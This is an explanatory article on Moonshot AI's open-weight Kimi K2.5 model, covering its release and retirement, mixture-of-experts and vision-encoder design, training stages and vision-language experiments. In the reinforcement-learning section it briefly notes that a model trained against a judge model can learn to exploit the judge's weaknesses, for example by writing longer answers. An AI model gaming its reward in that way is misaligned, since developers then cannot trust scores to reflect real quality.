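# Kimi K2.5: Moonshot AI's open-weight model and its 100-agent swarm

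## What Moonshot released, and what has happened to it since

Kimi K2.5 is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026. It reads text, images and video and writes text, including code. It is an open-weight model. Moonshot published its weights, the roughly one trillion numbers that determine its output, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Moonshot released it with Agent Swarm, a mode in which K2.5 divides a task among up to 100 copies of itself that work at the same time. Moonshot has since released larger and stronger models. It switched K2.5 off on its own services on 31 August 2026, but the weights remain available elsewhere.

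### Moonshot and the first K2 models

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, who had studied together at Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023. Yang, the chief executive, had worked at Google Brain and Meta. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is Yang's English nickname. Moonshot gave that name to its first chatbot in October 2023. The chatbot's selling point was that it could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation. Alibaba and Tencent are among the main investors. A funding round in July 2026 valued the company at 35 billion US dollars.

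K2.5 builds on Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. Like other language models, K2 reads and writes text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. A model might read "moonshot" as "moon" followed by "shot". In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. A network with random parameters is no more likely to continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris" than with thousands of other tokens. Each time the training text continues with "Paris", the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make that continuation more likely. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2.5*, the later model's technical report (Kimi Team, 2026).

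A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in a list of exam problems. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests by training it on example responses, such as a good reply to a request for a spreadsheet formula. Moonshot released K2 both with and without this fine-tuning. In its launch post, *Kimi K2*, the company offered Kimi-K2-Base to researchers who wanted to do their own fine-tuning and Kimi-K2-Instruct to people who wanted a model ready for chat.

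K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, its active parameters, on any one token. It does this with a design called a mixture of experts, in which much of the network consists of separate sub-networks, the "experts", and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. K2 and K2.5 both have 384 experts, of which the router picks 8. Those 8 are about 2 per cent of the experts, but the active parameters are about 3 per cent of the total because every token also passes through some shared parts of the network. K2 therefore needs the memory of a trillion-parameter model but does the arithmetic of a far smaller one.

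K2 took in and produced only text, and Moonshot had not trained it to reason at length before answering, as *Born To Be Agentic*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted at the time. Moonshot removed the second limitation first, with K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025.

Developers usually teach long reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, then a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In some of the tasks Moonshot used to train K2.5, the model had to count the objects in a picture. The reward depended on the final count, so the model could develop its own method of counting.

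K2 Thinking was also an agent, a model that works on a task over many steps and uses outside software. Each request to that software, such as a web search or the running of a short program, is a tool call. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a PhD-level mathematics problem that the model solved in 23 steps by alternating between reasoning and tools. According to the company, the model could make up to 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Because the calls ran one after another, a job that needed 300 searches took about 300 times as long as one search. Agent Swarm was meant to cut this delay.

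### The release of 27 January 2026

Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing K2's pretraining on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual material, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In an image, each token represents a small patch. The model can process about 256,000 tokens at once, roughly two novels' worth of English text.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, describes several ways to use the model. The Kimi website and app offered four modes: K2.5 Instant, which answered at once; K2.5 Thinking, which reasoned first; K2.5 Agent, which came with tools already connected; and K2.5 Agent Swarm, a beta version with free credits for subscribers on the higher paid tiers. Developers could use the model in their own programs through an application programming interface (API). Moonshot also launched Kimi Code, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal or code editor and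 accepts text, images and video. It posted the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the technical report followed on 2 February.

Moonshot called all this "open-source", but it released less than that term usually covers. It published a single checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved after all the training was finished. The *Kimi K2.5* entry (2026) in the European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-supported database of what developers disclose, lists those final weights as available but records that no weights from before fine-tuning and no training code were found. Moonshot's code repository for the model contained no code. A company can therefore download K2.5 and train it further on its own documents, but it cannot repeat Moonshot's training or check what was in the data. The licence is also a modified one. The software developer Simon Willison had already described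 the earlier model's version of it as "not quite open source" in *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison (2026) noticed that the company wrote "open weight" throughout instead.

At launch, Moonshot called K2.5 "the most powerful open-source model to date" and said it was particularly strong at coding. The company's benchmark table compared it with three closed American models but only two open-weight ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 on text and Qwen3-VL on vision. Other Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models that same month, so the comparison covered far fewer models than the claim implies.

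Moonshot's second claim was that at large scale, the trade-off between vision and language disappears and the two abilities "improve in unison". Developers have often added images late in a language model's development, and there is a standing worry that this weakens its language ability. If true, Moonshot's claim would matter to anyone training a model to handle both text and images. The evidence comes from Moonshot's own training experiments.

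Moonshot's most noticed claim was that a swarm of up to 100 subagents, copies that each take one part of a task, could make up to 1,500 tool calls and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The model split the work itself, so nobody had to define the subagents' roles in advance. The 4.5 figure is the top of a range that starts at 3, and it comes from wide search, where the task is to collect many separate facts. Looking up the founding dates of a hundred companies, for example, is easier to divide than a proof in which each line depends on the one before, because no lookup has to wait for another. The claim covers only time, and a hundred agents may use more computing power than one even if they finish sooner.

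### Successors and retirement

K2.5 was Moonshot's newest model for just under twelve weeks. The table lists the main releases in the line and when Moonshot withdrew the older ones. The withdrawal dates come from Moonshot AI's *Model List* for developers.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Main change | Withdrawn by Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Text only, no long reasoning | 25 May 2026 |
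| K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 1 trillion | Long reasoning with tools | 25 May 2026 |
| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 1 trillion | Images and video, Agent Swarm | 31 August 2026 |
| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 1 trillion | Longer coding tasks, larger swarm | |
| K2.7 Code | June 2026 | 1 trillion | Specialised for coding | |
| K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | New architecture, 1-million-token context window | |
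| K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | K3 with much more reinforcement learning | |

K2.6 was the same size as K2.5 and a good deal better at agent work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports a swarm limit of 300 subagents, up from 100, and a score of 50.0 on Toolathlon, a test of work with many different software tools, up from K2.5's 27.8. K3 was a bigger change. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* places it behind the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but ahead of every other model the company tested. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and Moonshot promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. K2.5's scores, and the rivals in its benchmark table, date from early 2026.

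On 24 August, Moonshot announced on social media that K2.5, its first trillion-parameter multimodal model, would leave service at the end of the month, as the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported in *月之暗面：第一代万亿参数多模态模型Kimi K2.5本月底结束服役* (2026). The shutdown came at 16:00 on 31 August. Since then, according to Moonshot AI's *Platform changelog*, requests for K2.5 return an error saying the model does not exist, and the company advises developers to move to K3. The remaining K2 models may follow by the end of December, according to a notice on Moonshot's pricing page cited by the software directory TrustList in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

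Because Moonshot published K2.5's weights, the shutdown doesn't end access to the model, as it usually would for a closed model whose developer holds the only copies. A week before the shutdown, Moonshot's Hugging Face page still had instructions for loading K2.5. Volunteers had long since made their own versions, such as mlx-community's *Kimi-K2.5*, a copy in the format of MLX, a software library for Apple computers. Moonshot could take down its page, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

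Running a trillion-parameter model takes expensive hardware, however, and most users had relied on a company to do it for them. Those companies set their own end dates. Baseten, an American host, announced in its *Model API Deprecation (GLM 5.1, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron Super 120B)* that its shared K2.5 service would stop on 24 July. CloudBase's *Notice on the Offline of Kimi-K2.5 Model* set the same date as Moonshot, 31 August. Cloudflare announced in *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) that from 30 May it would automatically send K2.5 requests to K2.6, at K2.6's higher price. A researcher who tested "K2.5" through that service in June would have measured K2.6.

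The shutdown also makes Moonshot's results harder to check. In the launch post, Moonshot advised anyone who wanted to reproduce the official scores to use its own API, and pointed users of other hosts to a tool for finding the accurate ones. Testers can no longer use Moonshot's API for K2.5, so they have to rent the model from a host that still offers it or run the weights themselves. Either way, they have to supply the surrounding software, including search tools and the code that starts the subagents and collects their results. A score that differs from Moonshot's could then come from the setup as easily as from the model.

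### Who produced the evidence

Most of the detailed evidence about K2.5 comes from Moonshot. The company ran the training experiments, which outsiders cannot repeat without the data and code. It also measured the swarm's speed and compiled the launch benchmarks, some of which were internal tests that only Moonshot could run. Outside organisations and academics have since tested the finished model, including its safety, sometimes for their own purposes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), for instance, estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall. It estimated 1.4 trillion parameters for K2.5 in thinking mode and 909 billion for K2.6, although the two models are the same size. Programmers and reviewers have also described working with K2.5, usually after a handful of tasks and without a controlled comparison. Other evidence comes from what people have done with the model. For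 example, Anysphere, the American company behind the code editor Cursor, built its own coding model, Composer 2, on K2.5.

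## The model's design and training

K2.5 consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder converts images and video into vectors (lists of numbers). The projector, a small network, converts those vectors into a format the language model can use. The language model is K2 with further training. Anyone can check this structure in the published weights. The encoder and projector together take up about 899 megabytes in Drifter4242's *Kimi-K2.5 Vision Weights*, a copy for use on Apple computers. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 450 million parameters, less than 0.05 per cent of the whole model.

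### From a photo to an answer

Kimi K2.5's image encoder, MoonViT-3D, processes pictures at their original resolution, which helps with small print. Many earlier encoders accepted only one image size, so developers had to shrink a large picture or cut it into tiles. MoonViT-3D divides each picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A photo of a receipt that is 840 pixels wide and 1,120 high, for example, becomes 60 columns and 80 rows, or 4,800 patches. The encoder lays the patches end to end in a single sequence, so pictures of different shapes can share a training batch.

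A flat sequence loses the picture's layout, so the encoder also needs each patch's position. Moonshot first built the encoder for a much smaller model, and the Kimi Team's *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways it records position. The first is a table of learned position vectors, stretched to fit the picture. Stretching becomes less precise as pictures get larger, so Moonshot added a second method, which encodes each patch's row and column by rotating the vectors used in attention. Attention updates each vector with information from the others. After 27 layers, the vector for a patch that shows half of a "7" also reflects the digits on either side.

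The projector then joins each two-by-two block of patches, which reduces the 4,800 patches to 1,200 tokens. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes on *Kimi K2.5*, each patch vector has 1,152 numbers, and K2 uses 7,168 for every token. The projector therefore converts the 4,608 numbers in each block of four patches into 7,168. K2 splits the question into a handful of tokens from a vocabulary of about 160,000 and looks up a vector of 7,168 numbers for each one. The language model receives the picture and the question as one sequence of a little over 1,200 vectors.

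That sequence passes through 61 layers. In each layer, attention first lets the vector for "wine" in the question draw on the part of the picture where the word and its price appear. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The first layer has one network for all tokens. In each of the other 60, the router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, and every token also goes through a shared expert. Image tokens use the same experts as text tokens.

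Nearly all of the model's trillion parameters are in its experts, based on the dimensions in NVIDIA's reference card. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The 384 experts in each of 60 layers therefore hold about 1.01 trillion parameters. A single token uses nine experts per layer, or about 24 billion parameters, and attention and the other shared parts bring the total per token to about 32 billion.

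Moonshot took the general design from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, but raised the number of experts from 256 to 384. In Moonshot's small-scale experiments for K2, adding experts lowered the prediction error even when the number used per token stayed the same. A model that used one expert in 8 needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach a given error as a model that used one in 48. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel copies of attention in each layer, from 128 to 64. In its tests, doubling the heads reduced the error by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, but would have raised the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83 per cent. An agent's history of searches and results can easily reach that length.

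After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in the answer. The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

### Video

At 1,200 tokens a frame, a video would soon fill the context window. MoonViT-3D therefore processes up to four consecutive frames together. It puts their patches into one sequence, applies attention across them, and then averages the vectors at each position across the frames. Four frames then take up as many tokens as one, so a video four times as long fits in the same space.

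For its tests on long videos, Moonshot used 2,048 frames at a resolution of up to 448 pixels. A frame of 448 by 448 pixels has 1,024 patches, or 256 tokens after the projector. Without averaging, 2,048 such frames would take up 524,288 tokens, twice K2.5's context window. Averaging reduces this to 131,072 tokens, half the window.

Attention runs across the four frames before the averaging, so the vectors can already contain information about movement. A plain average would lose the order of the frames, and a door opening could look the same as a door closing. Moonshot AI credits the attention step with better results on fast motion. The encoder uses the same parameters for still pictures and video, so it can apply what it learned from one to the other.

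### Pretraining

Moonshot trained the encoder first, starting from SigLIP, a Google encoder already trained to match pictures with captions. It connected the encoder to Moonlight, a Moonshot language model with about 3 billion active parameters, and trained the encoder on about 1 trillion tokens of pictures and videos paired with text. The text included descriptions from web pages, machine-written captions, object coordinates and any writing visible in the picture. The training adjusted the encoder so that its vectors helped Moonlight predict this text.

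For Kimi-VL, Moonshot had also used a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to place a picture's vector close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. The company dropped this loss for K2.5 and did not publish a comparison of the two methods. In a very short second step, it trained only the projector, to connect the encoder to K2.

K2.6 has the same kind of encoder, and Aquiles-ai's *MoonViT-3D* offers a copy of it in the K2.5 format. Moonshot trained K3's encoder from scratch instead of starting from SigLIP, according to AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*.

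The main stage trained the model jointly on text and visual material, using about 15 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 4,096. Moonshot had already pretrained K2 on text alone, using 15.5 trillion tokens according to K2's technical report and 15 trillion according to K2.5's. The language model inside K2.5 has therefore trained on about 30 trillion tokens, roughly half of them before it received any visual input. Moonshot describes the starting point as a "near-end" checkpoint of K2 but does not specify how close it was to the end of pretraining.

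K2's pretraining had also given Moonshot a way to keep such a large run stable. The company used Muon, an optimiser, the procedure that decides how much to change each parameter after a batch of data. A model learns more from each token with Muon than with the more common AdamW, but in a trial of Muon on a 53-billion-parameter model, some attention scores rose above 1,000. Scores that high can make the training error jump or the run fail. Moonshot added QK-Clip, a rule that shrinks the responsible weights whenever a score exceeds 100. K2 then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a jump in the error. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip, and K2.5 builds on it.

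The last stage trained the model to handle long inputs. Sequences of 4,096 tokens contain no examples of words that are 100,000 tokens apart. Moonshot used a technique called YaRN, which rescales the model's representation of distance, and continued training on higher-quality data in increasingly long sequences. The final limit is 262,144 tokens, 64 times the original.

Moonshot has not published how much computation all this took, but a standard rule of thumb gives an estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For the joint stage, that gives

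6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations.

K2's pretraining took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations by the same rule, for a combined total of almost 6 × 10^24. The encoder stage adds about 1 per cent to the K2.5 figure, because Moonlight is much smaller than K2. The estimate leaves out the extra computation for attention in long sequences, all the reinforcement learning and any experiments or failed runs. At an assumed 400 trillion operations per second per chip, the joint stage would take about 2 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on an assumed 2,048 chips.

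### Training data

The text came from four areas: the web, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Compared with K2, Moonshot increased the share of code and added more complete software projects, in which a change to one file can break another. It also added bug reports, code reviews and change histories, which give the model more to learn from than finished programs alone.

Good text is limited, and a model trained on the same text many times starts to memorise it. For K2, Moonshot had another language model rewrite some of the text in different styles, and checked that the meaning stayed the same. In a test on an early checkpoint, one pass over ten different rewritings gave 28.9 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 23.8 per cent for ten passes over the original text. In the large collections, the company rewrote each text no more than twice. It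 processed K2.5's text in mostly the same way, and limited how many times it trained the model on each source.

Moonshot AI sorts the visual data into seven categories:

- pictures with captions
- pages that mix text and pictures, from books, websites and tutorials
- documents and other images containing text to be read
- academic material
- images marked with the position or outline of objects
- video
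- recordings of computer use

Moonshot AI strictly limited the number of machine-written captions, because a caption that mentions an object missing from the picture teaches the model to invent things.

Moonshot used training data for two abilities it advertised, coding from pictures and using a computer. For coding from pictures, the company paired code with a screenshot of what the code produces, such as the HTML of a web page with an image of the page. For computer use, it collected screenshots from desktop computers, phones and websites, along with the actions taken at each step. People demonstrated some of these actions. A model can learn from such recordings which button to click for a given request.

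Moonshot does not list the websites, books or datasets it used, and it has not disclosed the training cost. It says it kept the proportion of visual tokens moderate and constant throughout the joint stage. It published experiments comparing several proportions but does not say which one it used. DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* lists both the training data and the training methods as undisclosed, but Moonshot's technical report describes the methods at some length.

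### Fine-tuning

Moonshot generated the example responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with K2, K2 Thinking and unreleased in-house models, each specialised in one area. It then filtered the responses using human annotators and several rounds of checking. The company names only its own models as sources, which is relevant to the later accusations of distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model). The examples at this stage were text only, which Moonshot calls zero-vision SFT.

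K2.5's fine-tuning followed the procedure Moonshot AI had built for K2, which it described in more detail than K2.5's. To teach tool use, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had language models invent over 20,000 more. It gave different sets of tools to thousands of simulated agents and wrote tasks for them, each with a list of conditions for success. A task might be to move a meeting using calendar and email tools. A language model played the user, and another program imitated the tools, sometimes returning errors on purpose. A judge model then checked each run against the conditions, and Moonshot kept only the successful runs as training examples. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran the code and checked it with tests, because an imitation might accept code that does not work.

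### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, K2.5 made several attempts at each problem, and Moonshot updated the model with this formula, slightly condensed here:

L = E[ (1/N) Σ ( Clip(ρ, α, β) × (r − r̄) − τ (log ρ)² ) ]

The sum Σ runs over every token of every attempt, N is the total number of those tokens, and E is the average over problems. Training increases L. (Moonshot writes of minimising it, which works only with the sign reversed.)

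The term r − r̄ is the score of an attempt minus the average score of all attempts at the same problem. If three of eight attempts at a math problem are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.375. Each correct attempt has a value of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem about how to score better.

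The ratio ρ compares the current model with the version that generated the attempt. If the older version gave a token a probability of 20 per cent and the current one gives it 22 per cent, ρ is 1.1. Because the attempts came from the older version, they become a less reliable guide as the model diverges from it. The last term penalises this divergence. At a ratio of 1.1, (log ρ)² is only 0.009, but at a ratio of 2 it is 0.48, over fifty times as much. τ sets the weight of the penalty.

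Clip excludes tokens whose probability has changed too much. If the logarithm of ρ lies between α and β, the token contributes to the update as usual. Otherwise, Moonshot sets its contribution to zero, whichever way the update would push the ratio. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, also has a clipping rule, but it ignores a token only when the update would push the ratio further out of range.

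Moonshot uses the stricter rule because its software for generating attempts and its software for training the model can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Some ratios are therefore wrong from the start, and a long agent run contains many thousands of tokens where this can happen. Moonshot found the rule essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. K2's formula compared the probabilities of whole responses and had no such clipping. Moonshot gives no values for α, β or τ, so another developer could copy the form of the method but would have to find the settings by trial and error.

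For tasks with a checkable answer, a fixed rule scored the result as right or wrong. Many visual tasks gave partial credit. When the model had to find an object, its score depended on how far its box overlapped the correct one. When it had to read text, its score depended on how many characters it got wrong, so reading "27.50" as "27.60" lost far fewer points than missing the price altogether. When it had to count objects, closer answers scored higher, so 11 was better than 20 if the picture contained 12. K2 checked the answers to complex visual puzzles. Moonshot also rewarded shorter responses, using a method called Toggle to stop the model from losing its ability to reason at length.

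No simple rule can score a polite email or a well-designed web page, so Moonshot used generative reward models, which are language models that assess a response against written criteria. K2 had already judged its own answers this way, comparing them in pairs, and Moonshot had kept updating the judge on problems with known answers. For K2.5, the company extended the method from conversation to coding, search and producing documents and websites. The criteria include helpfulness, the right amount of detail, the appearance of the result and strict adherence to instructions.

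A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, for example by writing longer answers if the judge scores them higher. Moonshot used several sets of criteria to make this harder. It did not report how often the judges agreed with human users, and the criteria are the company's own, so this part of the training is hard to assess from outside.

### Hardware

Moonshot trained K2.5 on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. Moonshot has not disclosed how many it used. The model is too large for one chip, so Moonshot divided the layers into 16 groups and spread the experts in each group over 16 chips. One copy of the model occupies 256 chips, or 32 servers of eight, and the company can add copies to train on any multiple of 32 servers. To save memory on the chips,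 it moved some intermediate results to the servers' main memory and recalculated others when it needed them.

The 16 groups work like an assembly line, with each group passing its results to the next. Developers usually place the vision encoder with the first group of layers, but that group's workload then varies widely, because one batch may contain a few small pictures and the next hundreds of large ones. When the first group falls behind, the other 15 have to wait. For Kimi-VL, Moonshot had manually moved some of the language model's layers out of the first group, which freed memory but did not balance the workload.

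For K2.5, Moonshot AI separated the image encoder from the language model's training pipeline, a method it calls the Decoupled Encoder Process. The encoder is small enough for every chip to hold a copy. At the start of each training step, the chips divide the images evenly, run the encoder and keep only its final output. The language model then trains as it would on text. At the end of the step, the chips run the encoder again to recover the intermediate results they discarded, which they use to update the encoder. The second run adds little computation because the encoder is much smaller than the language model. Moonshot AI reports that training with images was 90 per cent as efficient as training on text alone.

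Reinforcement learning puts different demands on the hardware, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. In the system built for K2, the same chips alternated between generating attempts and training on them, and loading the updated parameters for the next round took less than 30 seconds. Agents add a further delay, since one may finish in a few steps while another waits for a long program to run. Moonshot's system for K2.5 manages up to 100,000 agent tasks at once to keep the chips busy. It can also pause an unfinished task and resume it in the next round, so a slow agent doesn't hold up the rest.

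## Experiments on training text and vision together

Moonshot bases its claim that vision and language "improve in unison" on a few experiments from K2.5's development. The company compared schedules for adding images during pretraining, tried fine-tuning the model without images, and measured its text ability before and after reinforcement learning on visual tasks. It also tested Toggle, its method for shortening the model's reasoning.

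### When to add images

When developers add images late in training, the images often make up half or more of the data in that last phase. Moonshot AI compared a late start with two earlier ones. Every run used the same number of text tokens and vision tokens, with vision making up 10 per cent of the total. One run used 10 per cent vision from the start. Another used only text for the first half, then 20 per cent vision. The third used only text until training was 80 per cent complete, then 50 per cent vision.

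| Vision added | Vision share from then on | Vision knowledge | Vision reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The early schedule had the best score in every column except text reasoning, where it trailed by 0.1 points. Its largest leads over the late schedule were 4.8 points in vision reasoning and 4.2 in reading text. The other gaps ranged from 0.7 to 2.4 points. Moonshot does not give the size of the test models, the benchmarks behind each column or how many times it repeated the runs. The differences in code and text reasoning are small enough to be chance. The vision differences are less likely to be, because all three vision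 scores fall with each later start.

Text ability also dipped when vision data was added halfway through training or late, then gradually recovered, though the late run had only a fifth of its training left to do so. Moonshot thinks the sudden change of data disrupts what the model has learned about language. Text ability was steadier in the run that added vision early. Moonshot doesn't report how large the dip was.

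The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of the share of vision data. Moonshot kept the total amount of vision data fixed, so every later start needed a higher share. The late model may have done worse because images came late, or because they suddenly made up half of its data. A run with 50 per cent vision data for the first fifth of training and only text afterwards would have helped, since it would differ from the late run only in timing. The learning rate, which sets how much each batch of data changes the model, could also matter. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, so late data has less effect. Moonshot does not describe the learning rate it used in these runs.

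The comparison also had no run without images, so it can't show whether images help or harm text ability, which is half of Moonshot's claim.

Moonshot did not train K2.5 on the schedule that performed best. It built the model on the text-only K2, so it added vision data roughly halfway through training, as in the 20 per cent run. It mixed text and vision at a constant ratio only in the second half, although it writes that it did so "throughout the entire training process". Moonshot does not report whether K2.5's text ability dipped when it added the images.

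### Early mixing in other models

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, ran a similar comparison on models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on 56 billion tokens of text and captioned pictures, and the runs differed only in when they introduced the pictures. The run that introduced them earliest used 45 per cent picture data throughout, far more than Moonshot's 10 per cent.

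Introducing picture data later made these models worse at predicting text but better at predicting captions. In one late run of the larger model, picture data made up 78 per cent of the mix once it was introduced. That run's error on text was 3.16, compared with 3.03 for the earliest start, and its error on captions was 0.90, compared with 0.97. Better caption prediction did not reliably lead to better answers about pictures. On MME, a test of yes-or-no questions, the same two runs scored 70.6 and 70.9 per cent. The results agree with Moonshot's on text but don't reproduce its gains in vision.

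Liew and colleagues also varied the share of visual data while introducing it at the same point in training, which Moonshot did not do. A higher share damaged text prediction more. In runs on web pages that mix text and pictures, the damage hardly depended on how much text the model had already seen. If the same is true of larger models, Moonshot's late run lost text ability mainly because its data changed abruptly, rather than because it started late. On captions, the advantage of starting late shrank with model size, from a gap of 0.159 between the earliest and latest runs for the smaller model to 0.095 for the larger one, so the researchers recommend early mixing for large models. K2.5 is about a thousand times the size of their larger model.

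Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford made the same recommendation in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). They trained models that both read and generate images, and checked their main findings on mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training on text and images together from the start worked better than adding images later. Models that got images late relied too heavily on what they had learned from text, which the researchers call "vision laziness". Such a model might call a green banana yellow.

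Moonshot's stronger claim, that images improve text ability, has less support. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to a fixed 50 billion tokens of text. Language scores fell slightly, which the paper attributes largely to the difference between captions and ordinary text. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data, however, improved results in every category of visual test. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that images had almost no effect on text, with predictions improving slightly on one collection of writing and worsening slightly on another. In these experiments, the benefit was mostly to vision from text, and early mixing mainly limited the harm to text.

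### Fine-tuning without images

A model that has only been pretrained does not normally use tools on images. This is hard to teach with reinforcement learning alone, because a model that never tries to measure or crop an image produces no successful attempts to reward. Developers usually solve this by training the model on example solutions that include images. According to Moonshot AI, these examples tend to cover only simple diagrams and a few operations, such as cropping, rotating and flipping.

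Moonshot's zero-vision SFT uses only text examples, which are more plentiful and more varied than examples with images. The model performs every image operation by writing Python code. It can open a picture as a file and process it much like any other data, and Python's image libraries offer far more operations than cropping and flipping.

In one of Moonshot's examples, a user asks K2.5 what percentage of a pie chart is green or blue. The chart has a red, a blue and a green section, with no numbers. K2.5 writes a program that sorts the pixels by colour and counts 26,994 red, 13,752 blue and 18,032 green ones. These add up to 58,778, but a separate count of all the coloured pixels gives 61,609. K2.5 suggests that black borders or blurred edges explain the difference, and divides by the smaller number:

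(13,752 + 18,032) / 58,778 ≈ 54.1%

Dividing by the larger number would have given 51.6 per cent, so the answer depended on noticing the mismatch as well as on counting.

In another example, K2.5 solves a maze. It estimates the positions of the two ends, a bell and an ant, by looking at the picture. It then uses code to convert the maze to black and white and run a standard search, which finds a route of 3,288 pixels.

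Both examples come from the finished K2.5, so they also reflect its reinforcement learning. After zero-vision SFT alone, the model sometimes ignored the image. Moonshot then trained it on tasks that required the image: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and answering visual maths and science questions. Scores on four visual benchmarks rose as this training continued. Moonshot also fine-tuned the model further on its own successful attempts at these tasks.

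Moonshot reports that fine-tuning on text and images together gave "much worse" results on visual tasks that involve tools. It describes these experiments as preliminary and publishes no scores from them. It suggests that a lack of high-quality visual examples may explain the result. If so, better examples might have reversed it.

Microsoft's Mage team, citing K2.5 as its inspiration, published a fuller test in *Mage-VL* (2026). It trained one model on images, then on visual instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning on visual problems. For a second model, it replaced the visual instructions with written maths and code problems containing a similar number of tokens. The second model averaged 54.3 per cent on 24 visual benchmarks, against 49.0 for the first, and scored higher on 19 of them. It also reached its best result after 2,175 steps of reinforcement learning, while the first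 model took 4,415.

The text-trained model led by an average of 7.9 points in reasoning but only 0.6 in general questions about pictures. On RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, it scored 55.7 per cent, against 62.7 for the other model. The two sets of training examples also differed in subject, so some of the advantage may come from practice in maths and code rather than from leaving out images. Moonshot's claim also covers tool use, but the benchmarks mostly test answers to questions about pictures. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a model can skip visual fine-tuning if reinforcement learning on images follows. Microsoft did not use the method in the released version of Mage-VL but plans to use it in future versions.

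### Text scores after visual training

Moonshot AI also tested K2.5 on text before and after the reinforcement learning on visual tasks. All three scores it published went up:

| Test | What it covers | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 84.7 | 86.4 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.3 | 86.4 | 2.1 |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about long documents | 56.7 | 58.9 | 2.2 |

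MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a gain of 1.7 points means roughly 200 more correct answers, too many to attribute to chance. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so its gain means about four more correct answers.

Moonshot's explanation is that visual tasks such as counting and reading text make the model more certain when it extracts structured information, including from writing. The company has not published the analysis behind this. The explanation fits LongBench v2, where the answer is somewhere in a long document, better than a physics question.

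The text scores may have risen after the visual training simply because K2.5 got more practice at reasoning. The visual tasks included maths and science problems, and a geometry problem with a diagram still takes a chain of reasoning in words. Reinforcement learning on such problems could improve that reasoning even if the pictures contributed nothing. To test this, Moonshot would have needed to give the same checkpoint an equal amount of reinforcement learning on written problems in the same subjects and see whether the text scores rose as much. Moonshot reports no such run, so the results don't establish that training on images itself improved K2.5's performance on text.

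The results do suggest that visual training did no harm on these three tests, which matters because training a model on one kind of task can weaken it on others. Based on these results, Moonshot organised the rest of the reinforcement learning by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning or coding, and mixed written and visual problems within each.

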